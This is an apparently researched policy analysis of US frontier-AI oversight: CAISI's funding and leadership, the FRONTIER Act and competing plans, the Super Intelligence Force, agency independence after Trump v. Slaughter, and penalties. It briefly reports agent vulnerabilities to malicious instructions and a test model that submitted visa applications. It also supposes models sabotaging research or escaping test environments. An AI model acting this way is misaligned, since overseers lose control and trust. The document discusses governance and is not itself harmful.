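The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick reorganized it as CAISI in June 2025. Congress funds it but has never passed a law establishing it or listing its duties. A commerce secretary could therefore close it or change its mission without asking Congress.

CAISI has about $15 million to spend this year. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year federal loan. NIST, its parent agency, received $1.85 billion, according to an April letter from House members published by ARI (2026), so CAISI's appropriation is about half of one percent of NIST's budget. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year just to carry out the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three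 times its staff of about 30.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still settling in (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). According to Transformer, the White House forced Burns out after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. Fall resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, left at about the same time. In November the center still had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

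CAISI has done useful technical work despite its size. In 2025 it found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That September it reported that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Its recent record is harder to judge. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and mention none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

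In June 2026 the administration reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised the order in a June 26 letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Without published assessments, Congress and the public can't tell whether CAISI's tests are good or whether anyone acts on the results.

### Strengthening CAISI

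The most modest plan is Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June. It would establish CAISI in law, authorize $20 million a year and order a study of moving it out of NIST. FedScoop reported that Obernolte thinks the center will need about $100 million a year, but a House rule on spending ceilings blocked amendments that would have added more money.

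The Great American AI Act draft did offer these resources. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, fees from developers and the independent verification organizations (IVOs), and power to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, under a director appointed by the secretary, and CAISI would have licensed the IVOs.

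The two budgets differ mainly in how many staff they would pay for. If half of the money goes to computing and contracts, and each employee costs $400,000 a year including benefits and overhead, a budget of $20 million would pay for 25 people, slightly fewer than CAISI has now. With $100 million, the agency could employ 125, about as many as it might take to assess the five largest developers thoroughly twice a year.

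Pay matters because the normal federal pay scale stops just under $200,000, and a senior researcher at a leading developer can earn several times that. OpenAI proposes the kind of flexible hiring Congress allowed for the CHIPS for America semiconductor program, along with temporary "tours of duty" for researchers from outside government. It would also have CAISI's director report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. The director is now one level lower, under the head of NIST.

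OpenAI's plan is also the most specific about classified information. Checking whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct requires someone who knows the right answer, and that person needs a security clearance. Under the plan, the security and scientific agencies would have to lend CAISI staff and data, and CAISI would get access to classified computers. NIST already has a small part in this kind of work. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* lists it among the bodies that the June executive order assigned to the classified cyber benchmark.

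### Starting a new office

The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. The U.S. House text gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position it creates in a single line of its definitions. The text provides no budget or special hiring powers for the office. The registration fee would cover only the cost of registration, so the office would need a separate appropriation to write rules, license IVOs or read incident reports.

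The office would also have only 180 days after the bill became law to issue three sets of regulations and set up two reporting systems, and the bill requires it to invite public comment on the regulations. If the Under Secretary took office after 60 days and the public had 60 days to comment, 60 days would be left to draft the rules, consider the comments and write the final versions. CISA, an established agency with a far larger staff, missed a much longer deadline for its incident-reporting rule. Congress could avoid some of this delay by having CAISI's staff write the first rules and then transferring them to the new office.

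*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that every other under secretary of commerce needs Senate confirmation. The one running this office would need only the commerce secretary's approval. That is probably constitutional, because Congress may let department heads appoint lower-ranking officers whom they supervise. Skipping confirmation is also quicker, but senators would have no chance to question the person who would decide what every safety framework must contain.

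The commerce secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary about emergency orders but could ignore the advice. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has published methods for such assessments. A secretary who never published these methods could suspend a model without written technical analysis from the government's experts, which would repeat one of the main faults of the June shutdown.

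Trahan has since proposed an office led by an assistant secretary whom the Senate would have to confirm. Five senators made a similar proposal in December 2024. Their Preserving American Dominance in AI Act called for an AI Safety Review Office led by an under secretary nominated by the White House, MeriTalk reported. Confirmation would give the official some standing with Congress, and a nominee would have to make commitments in public. But confirmation often takes six months or more, so the rules could be due before anyone was in charge. An assistant secretary would also rank below the under secretary who runs export controls, which could matter if the two disagreed about a model.

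### The Super Intelligence Force

While Congress debated these offices, President Trump announced his own task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

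The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

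The security-led body that Trump announced has advantages. Its members can read intelligence about how foreign governments and criminals use AI, and they can call on the NSA's hackers and the Pentagon's weapons specialists. It also held its first official meeting 11 days after the announcement, which would take a statutory agency months.

But all four leaders have other demanding jobs, and none of them is an AI scientist. No statute backs the warning to companies, although developers who remember June may obey it anyway. Under the reporting system, a company might hesitate to tell the Pentagon about a failure, because the Pentagon buys developers' models and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Because the task force answers directly to the White House, its members have little protection if they reach a conclusion the president dislikes.

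### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has traditionally protected regulators from political pressure by creating independent commissions. The FTC, for example, has five commissioners who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law, a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The independent licensing body that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed for AI in 2023 could have worked similarly.

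That protection is now largely gone. Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without cause in March 2025. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the firing was lawful, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress limit such removals. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). An AI commission that issued rules, licensed evaluators or suspended models would exercise the same kind of power, so a president could fire its members too.

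The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 on the same day, it kept the protection for the Fed's governors because it considered the central bank unique in American history, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the two rulings left "necessary but undefined exceptions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. A new AI regulator would probably have a weaker case for an exception, because the Court relied on a long tradition of independent central banking and a new agency has no such history.

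A commission would still have some advantages over a single official. Members of both parties would see the evidence, and a dissenting commissioner could publish objections. But a president could remove the dissenters, as Trump did when he fired both of the FTC's Democrats. Five commissioners would also take longer to appoint than one official and might decide more slowly in an emergency.

The ruling concerns who can be fired, and a president must still obey statutes, so Congress could write some independence into the agency's duties. If a law required CAISI to publish a summary of every assessment within 60 days, an official who suppressed one would be breaking the law. In June, an instruction from the administration was enough. Congress could also place a testing team in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president can't fire. The team could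 test models and publish the results but couldn't issue orders, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress can't give executive power to an official it can remove.

The table compares the designs. It assumes that Congress would fund a commission adequately, which it has not done for CAISI.

| Design | Expertise and pay | Classified knowledge | Speed | Independence from industry | Independence from the White House |
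|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's permanent CAISI | Good; flexible hiring | Good; borrowed staff and secure computers | Good; existing staff, with duties added gradually | Mixed; it would develop some methods with developers | Weak |
| Great American AI Act draft | Good; $100 million a year and higher pay | Unclear | Fairly good | Mixed; fees reduce reliance on Congress but come from the industry | Weak |
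| FRONTIER Act | Poor; no budget or special pay | Unclear | Poor; a new office with 180-day deadlines | Fairly good; binding rules | Weak |
| Trahan's assistant secretary | Depends on funding | Unclear | Slower still if the Senate delays | Fairly good | Slightly better; public confirmation |
| New commission | Potentially good | Depends on clearances | Slowest | Fairly good | Somewhat better, but members can be fired |
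| Super Intelligence Force | Mixed; strong in security | Best | Fastest | Mixed; it oversees a voluntary accord | None |

On these criteria, the best starting point is the June draft's version of CAISI, including its funding and pay, with the access to classified work that OpenAI proposes and a Senate-confirmed director, though no design gives much protection from a determined president.

### Capture by the industry

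Even without corruption, an AI agency could come to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee, because it would depend on them for models, technical knowledge and recruits.

Standards are one route. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of models' chemistry risks, through a partnership with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the test is meant to help government agencies assess those risks. Scale has relevant expertise, but Meta, whose models the government may want to test, bought 49% of the company in 2025. A company that helps write a test learns what it measures and could train its models to do well on it. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing the general method, keeping the questions secret and having people with no stake in a developer write some of them.

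The movement of staff between government and industry is harder to control. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before joining the government, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, later went to work for Anthropic. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and has opposed rules on model development. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to anger it, and still owning shares in it is a stronger reason. These examples don't show that any of the three favored an employer.

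Federal law already bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. After they leave, it also bars them from representing a company before the government on specific matters they handled, but not from taking a job at that company. The waiting period Anthropic suggests for private evaluators could apply to officials too, but one much longer than a year or two would drive away the researchers the agency most needs. OpenAI's tours of duty would bring in those researchers but worsen conflicts of interest, since most would expect to return to the industry. Researchers on these tours could teach, build tests and advise, while permanent staff decided whether a particular company had passed.

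The agency's mission can also lead it to favor the industry. When Lutnick announced the reorganization, NIST (2025) described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. A presentation by NIST (2026) in March listed five focus areas for the center. The first was to support the "diffusion and adoption" of AI throughout the economy, and the second was to encourage its adoption abroad. An office with those goals may be reluctant to announce that a leading American model is unsafe.

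Moving CAISI out of NIST would not remove this conflict, because the Commerce Department's own mission is to promote economic growth. Some members of Congress have considered the Energy, State or Defense Departments instead, according to Transformer. The Energy Department has nuclear expertise and powerful computers, and in 2025 its nuclear security agency helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. But the Energy Department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the Defense Department is one of their customers.

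Congress faced the same problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974, Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies. It could do something similar at little cost by leaving the promotion of American AI to other parts of the Commerce Department and making safety the new office's only job.

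## How would elected representatives and the public keep control?

OpenAI called its June blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who is running for majority leader, wants the American people to decide how AI develops, not a few technology executives, Giella reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). Almost nobody in Washington would disagree, so the phrase "democratic oversight" needs a test. Five questions provide one:

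- Did elected representatives set the goals?
- Can they see what companies and the agency are doing?
- Can they correct the agency when it does too much or too little?
- Can members of the public take part?
- Can people affected by a decision challenge it?

The June shutdown of Anthropic's models did badly on nearly all of these criteria. Congress had written the export-control law for other purposes, and House members had to ask afterward what authority the Commerce Department had used. The public had no say, and customers that lost access could only sue.

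### The tools

Congress's strongest tool is legislation, because officials can do only what a statute allows. Once a law is in force, Congress mostly relies on weaker tools. Senators can question a nominee before a confirmation vote and ask for public promises, such as publishing test results. Both chambers set the agency's budget each year and can attach conditions, such as withholding a quarter of the money until the agency delivers an overdue report.

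Committees can also hold hearings and subpoena documents, and companies may change their behavior in anticipation. Two weeks after the election, the law firm WilmerHale advised AI companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to review their past dealings with the government, prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress, and think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Oversight could therefore make companies' promises more accurate but also lead them to promise less.

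Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) have a legal right to see most agency records but usually not a private company's. For example, they could check how the Commerce Department handled OpenAI's incident reports, but they couldn't inspect OpenAI itself.

An expiry date forces Congress to look at a law again. The Great American AI Act draft would have ended its bar on state rules after three years, while the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. But an expiry date also means that a useful law can lapse for unrelated reasons. A law that lets companies share information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, and Roll Call noted that political objections to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had helped hold up the law's long-term renewal. A safer design would put an expiry date on the most contested powers and keep basic duties, such as incident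 reporting, permanently in force.

Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can cancel an agency's decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. The Congressional Review Act makes it easier for the Senate to vote down a new regulation, but the president can veto that too.

The public's main formal tool is the comment process. An agency publishes a proposed regulation, anyone can send comments, and the agency must respond to the significant ones. If it doesn't, a court can strike down the regulation. Courts also hear claims that an agency exceeded its powers or acted without good reasons.

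### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to watch an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, members inspect a sample of the agency's work to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Members then respond to the complaints.

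McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer "fire alarms", which rely on complaints from affected people, to "police patrols", in which legislators examine a sample of an agency's decisions themselves. Patrols take time, and a small sample misses most violations. If an agency makes 100 decisions and two are bad, a committee that examines five at random has only about a 10% chance of finding either. People hurt by a bad decision often know about it already, and a legislator who fixes the problem for them gets the credit.

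But fire-alarm oversight works only if someone outside the developer can notice the problem. Hugging Face detected the July attack on its own systems, and by late August Representative Subramanyam was pushing for new language on containing models, as Kelley reported. If a model had instead sabotaged research inside its developer's data center, there would have been no outside victim to complain. Only employees and invited evaluators might have known, and the FRONTIER Act would not protect the employees from retaliation.

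The government's own testing has the same problem. In June, Senator Budd asked about the order for CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and ABC News reported that Congress asked further questions in August. Members noticed that assessments were missing because CAISI had published them before, but they couldn't tell what the missing ones contained. By contrast, the federal highway safety agency publishes its crash-test data, so a consumer group can spot a dangerous car without waiting for Congress. For frontier AI, Congress needs either regular monitoring by people with technical skills or laws that give outsiders enough information to raise an alarm.

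### Testing the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act partly meets the test on goals, because Congress would decide which catastrophes matter and how large they must be. But the Act would leave the hardest choice, how much risk to accept in return for a model's benefits, largely to unelected independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each IVO would propose its own method, and the Under Secretary, who is also unelected, would approve it.

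The visibility provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives text are strongest for emergency orders. Within three days of issuing or renewing an order, the Secretary of Commerce must send a copy, with the reasons, to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and both chambers' Judiciary Committees. The committees must also be notified within seven days when an order ends, and receive a report at least twice a year on every order, hearing and lawsuit. These documents must be unclassified as far as practicable. The recipients do not include the intelligence committees or the House science committee, which approved the bill to establish CAISI.

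The notices would cover only actions the Secretary takes, so the four committees would quickly learn of an order that went too far. But if an IVO warned the Secretary that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and the Secretary wrongly ignored the warning, the committees might never find out. The Act does not require anyone to tell Congress, and the twice-yearly report could leave the warning out. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to send the committees each warning and explain any decision not to act.

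Congress would learn much less about critical safety incidents. The Under Secretary would send it anonymized totals once a year, starting by January 1, 2028, leaving out anything that might compromise trade secrets or a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". If a developer lost control of a model in January 2028, Congress might not see the incident in the totals until the start of 2029. If a report listed 40 incidents, members couldn't tell whether one company was responsible for 35 of them. Developers' quarterly summaries on internal use would go to the Commerce Department but not to Congress.

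Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially. However, the Under Secretary must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Because the yearly totals cover only reviewed incidents, a report from the public could go both unreviewed and uncounted.

The Act exempts IVOs' reports from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. The sponsors had a good reason, since a full report might help someone get past a safeguard. The public would still get a redacted copy. Agencies cannot use FOIA exemptions to withhold records from Congress. But committees would have to ask for the reports, while a state attorney general who opted in would receive them automatically.

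The Act gives Congress few ways to correct the agency. The Under Secretary would not need Senate confirmation. The GAO's required yearly review would cover the market for IVOs, not the Under Secretary's performance, though committees could request a wider audit. They could also publicly question the Secretary about an emergency order they thought was a mistake, but they couldn't lift it.

The public could comment on all of the Act's regulations, including the minimum contents of safety frameworks and the rules for licensing IVOs. But the Under Secretary would approve each IVO's methods one license at a time, without public comment, and the Act would not require applicants to publish those methods.

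The right to challenge decisions would mainly help developers. A developer could contest an emergency order at a hearing and later in court, and a customer who lost access might be able to sue over a final order. A person who thought the Secretary should have stopped a dangerous model would probably have no case, because under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, courts presume they can't review an agency's choice not to enforce a law. Advocacy groups would have a better chance of suing over a missed deadline for regulations, but only if they could show the delay had harmed their members.

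### The OpenAI, Anthropic and Trahan versions

Representative Trahan's November revision would have the Senate confirm the head of the new office. Senators could ask the nominee to commit, for example, to reviewing reports from the public. This would only modestly improve Congress's ability to correct the agency, because a confirmed official could break a promise and would still answer to the president.

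Under OpenAI's plan, policymakers would rely on CAISI's published findings and on outside assessors for information. But companies would have to report only incidents "involving deployed models", so a model's escape during testing before release might go unreported. OpenAI published the plan a month before the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model.

The blueprint also leaves out public comment. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that when an agency updates its own standards, it is constantly open to influence from the most technically capable party. The Institute argues that open consultation guards against this and lets companies plan ahead. Existing law would still require CAISI to invite comments on most binding regulations. The omission matters more for testing methods, which CAISI could probably publish as guidance after consulting only the developers and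 other experts it works with.

Anthropic's framework would give the public the most to read, because an independent evaluator would publish a critique of each developer's risk report. Civil society groups could contribute to a yearly review of which developers the law covers. Incident reports would be exempt from public-records requests. An optional safeguard would bar the agency from favoring or punishing a developer on grounds unrelated to its models' evaluations or dangerous capabilities. This rule would have been useful to Anthropic in June, and it would equally protect a rival that a later administration disliked. Developers could challenge the agency through a fast court process, but the framework doesn't offer the public a similar process.

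The table assumes that Trahan's revision otherwise keeps the July bill's provisions.

| Plan | Did elected representatives set the goals? | Can they see? | Can they correct? | Can the public take part? | Who can challenge a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Partly; IVOs judge acceptable risk | Well on emergency orders; poorly on incidents and ignored warnings | Weakly; no confirmation or expiry date | Comments on regulations | Mainly developers |
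| Trahan's revision | Partly | As in the July bill | Somewhat better; Senate confirmation | Comments on regulations | Mainly developers |
| OpenAI | Partly; "severe risk" is undefined | Fairly well; incident reports cover only deployed models | Mainly through CAISI's budget and new laws | Can read findings; no comment process described | Not addressed |
| Anthropic | Partly; Congress would choose from a menu, but "significant" risk is undefined | Well; public risk reports and critiques | Depends on the menu | Can read critiques; civil society input on coverage | Developers |

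### Secrecy and technical skill

Even good reporting duties do little if Congress can't use the information. Members can receive classified briefings, but they can't repeat the contents to voters. A senator who learned from such a briefing that a popular model had failed a hacking test couldn't name the model at a public hearing. The agency should therefore publish at least the overall result of each test and classify only the details that would help an attacker.

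Congress also lacks technical staff. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science since the 1970s. The GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019, but it covers many fields besides AI. A committee that received METR's study of research at Anthropic, for example, would need someone who could judge whether the evidence supported its estimate.

For now, much of Congress's oversight consists of letters. In October, Senator Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, urged the administration to test models more rigorously for security threats and for attempts to escape test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A month earlier, 107 House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*).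 Neither letter was binding. House members can force a vote against the Speaker's wishes with a petition, but it needs 218 signatures, 111 more than the House letter had.

Several Democrats want a committee that works only on AI. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado put a similar idea to Van Hollen and Chuck Schumer, the two rivals for majority leader, in a November 19 letter that also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen responded by proposing a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers. The Center for American Progress also favors a joint committee, mainly because it considers automated AI research an urgent danger. In late November, Senate Democrats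 were still debating how best to act quickly (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

A dedicated committee could hire specialists and keep them for years. Officials could also brief one joint committee instead of several. Congress can create a joint committee through a resolution that doesn't go to the president, so President Trump couldn't veto it.

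The best precedent for a congressional committee on AI is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. It could write legislation, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". This gave members unusual knowledge of a secret and technical field. But the committee also became a champion of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee could likewise become a champion of the AI industry if its members and staff relied mainly on developers for advice.

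If the new committee could hold hearings but not write bills, the Commerce Committees would still control legislation, and the extra hearings might slow them down. Hickenlooper also says in his letter that he hopes the committee will help position Democrats as the party that Americans trust. Republicans would have little reason to join an effort with that purpose, and Democrats need some Republican votes to pass a law.

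### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Congress can't write every test into a statute, so it has to leave some decisions to officials. The Supreme Court has become more skeptical of broad delegations. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for decisions of great economic and political importance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. In *Loper Bright*, it ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes but accepted that Congress can expressly leave some choices to an agency.

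The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would probably survive these rules, because the text explicitly lets the Secretary suspend a model. The power to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks is more vulnerable. Suppose the Under Secretary used it to make every large developer pause training whenever AI was doubling the speed of that developer's research. Developers would argue that the power to regulate what a document contains doesn't include the power to halt an industry's research, and they might well win. If Congress wants the agency to have that power, the law should grant it explicitly.

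IVOs raise a related issue. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy program partly because a private company that helped run it remained under the agency's control. The present bill would probably survive a similar challenge, because IVOs mostly give advice and the Under Secretary licenses them. If Congress made their corrections binding, it should let developers appeal to the Under Secretary, so that a public official would make the final decision.

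Supporters of the Court's approach consider it democratic because it pushes elected representatives to make the big choices themselves. Opponents respond that Congress moves slowly and has not yet passed a frontier AI law. When a new danger falls outside an old statute's wording, the Court's approach may leave nobody able to act for years. Congress could reduce that risk by granting clear powers for the dangers it can foresee and requiring the agency to propose legislation for new ones.

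### What the public wants

Polls show strong support for AI rules, but the results depend on how pollsters word the choice. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents preferred rules by 80% to 9%. Because the question mentioned slower development, this result is more convincing than a poll that only asked whether AI should be safe. However, the question combined safety with data security, so a person who worried only about identity theft would have given the same answer as one who feared losing control of AI.

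In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of respondents worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. The question did not mention any drawbacks of regulation. Both polls predate the hacking incidents of 2026. Congress can learn from them that people want rules, but not whether people would rather have a cabinet secretary or a judge decide when to stop a model.

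Public comments can be more specific, but companies send many of the most influential ones. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 federal rules and found that agencies seemed to change them to suit businesses but not other commenters. Fake comments are another problem. When the Federal Communications Commission reconsidered its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models have since made it easier to write fakes that all look different. Agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count comments, which limits the harm, but officials could still overlook a good argument among millions of fakes.

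In a citizens' assembly, organizers choose a group by lottery to resemble the population, brief its members and give them time to argue before they make recommendations. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 people over three weekends to discuss the future of AI in Europe. But the panel met too late to influence the EU's AI Act, because negotiators had settled the law's main terms in December 2023.

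One company's public consultation had a small but traceable effect on its AI models. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants voted online, without the briefings and long discussions of a citizens' assembly. Anthropic decided which ideas to keep. It trained an experimental model on the results and later used one of the principles, on respecting disability rights, in its Claude 3 models.

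Ireland's assembly on abortion had much more influence. Parliament had arranged in advance for a response to the assembly's recommendations, and they led to a 2018 referendum that repealed the constitutional ban. None of the four federal AI plans includes an assembly. Congress could ask an assembly how much catastrophic risk people would accept for a given benefit, and require the Under Secretary to respond publicly before approving any IVO's method. The answer depends on values as much as expertise, but under the FRONTIER Act IVOs would mostly decide it in private.

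### Election money and company drafts

AI companies and investors also try to influence who writes the law. Leading the Future, a super PAC that can spend unlimited sums on elections, raised $125 million in 2025 for the midterms, more than eight times CAISI's budget for this year. The super PAC's main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races in 2026.

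Supporters of stronger rules have wealthy backers too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a Forbes account of a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws, in which ARI drew on donor networks focused on AI safety.

These sums don't show that the money changed any election result, but spending can also affect which bills are introduced. A legislator who sees a super PAC campaign against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and researchers have no good way to measure how often this happens.

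Critics object that AI companies are drafting the rules for their own oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a process in which lawmakers merely ratify companies' proposals is not democratic in spirit. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Common Cause, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do. If they are right, lawmakers can't easily tell when a company's proposal leaves out something important.

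The companies can reply that they know the technology best, and that a published plan is easier to criticize than a private conversation with a senator. OpenAI's blueprint also states that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. The FRONTIER Act lends this defense some support because it departs from both companies' plans. It would require reports of a loss of control even when nobody is hurt, which goes beyond Anthropic's plan, and would let the government stop a model, which OpenAI's plan would not.

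But publishing a plan doesn't prevent private lobbying, and OpenAI has both published a plan and lobbied privately. Its blueprint leaves the details to "policymakers, industry, and technical experts," a list that omits the public. Congress could answer the objection better by hiring technical staff who can draft and test provisions themselves. It could also require the new agency to publish any regulatory language a developer sends it, so anyone could see which parts of a rule the companies wrote.

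## What would happen to a company that breaks the rules or causes harm?

Suppose hackers steal a frontier model's weights, the developer hides the theft for 100 days, and the hackers use the model to shut down hospitals, causing $3 billion of damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could owe a fine of roughly $100 million for failing to report the theft. The hospitals would get none of the fine. To recover their losses, they would have to sue the developer under ordinary state law and prove that its carelessness led to the damage.

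### How large the fines are

In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The table shows what the maximum penalties would mean for a company of that size.

| Law or plan | Maximum penalty | For a company earning $185 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million per violation per day | 0.5% of daily revenue |
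| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 per day | Less than five seconds' revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if willful | 5.4% of daily revenue |
| Anthropic's plan | No figure; rises with repeat violations and global revenue | Depends on the rate Congress chooses |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue |
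| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | 0.5% of one day's revenue |

Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer releases a model 30 days before its transparency report is ready and makes an extra $5 million of profit a day. It gains $150 million and owes at most $30 million for that violation. The fine would have to be at least $5 million a day to cancel the gain, or $10 million a day if the company thought it had a 50% chance of being caught.

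The daily fine works better against long violations, since a developer that hid an incident for three years could owe more than $1 billion. The fine is also much harsher for small companies. A developer that barely met the Act's revenue test for "large" developers would take in about $46,000 a day, so one day's fine would cost it 22 days of revenue.

A fine based on revenue avoids this imbalance, which is the main advantage of the European approach. Anthropic proposes such a fine for developers that fail to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but leaves Congress to choose the percentage. OpenAI asks only for "enforceable consequences".

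### Who could sue under the FRONTIER Act

The Commerce Department could not fine anyone itself. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the U.S. Attorney General would have to sue for the penalty, and could also ask for an injunction, a court order to comply. The injunction may matter more than the initial penalty to a rich company, because a judge can keep raising the penalties for defying it. The judge would have to grant the injunction if a developer violated an emergency order or was about to.

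State attorneys general who opted in to receive developers' reports could also sue, except over emergency orders. They would normally have to first notify the U.S. Attorney General, who could join the case and appeal the result. They could not sue a company for violations that a federal case already covered.

If California sues a developer in March for hiding an incident and the U.S. Attorney General files a case over the same incident in May, California's case stops. It restarts only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. If the federal government settled for a token fine and the judge entered the settlement as a final judgment, California might never be able to resume its case. The rule protects companies from duplicate lawsuits, but an administration friendly to a developer could use it to shut down a state's case by filing a weak one. Congress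 could prevent this by requiring the judge to hear from the state before approving a settlement.

The Act also has a drafting error in its list of violations that carry fines for very large developers. The list includes the paragraph that lets state attorneys general opt in, which a developer can't violate. The drafters probably meant the next paragraph, which requires developers to keep assessment records for five years. As written, a company could destroy those records without risking a fine under that section.

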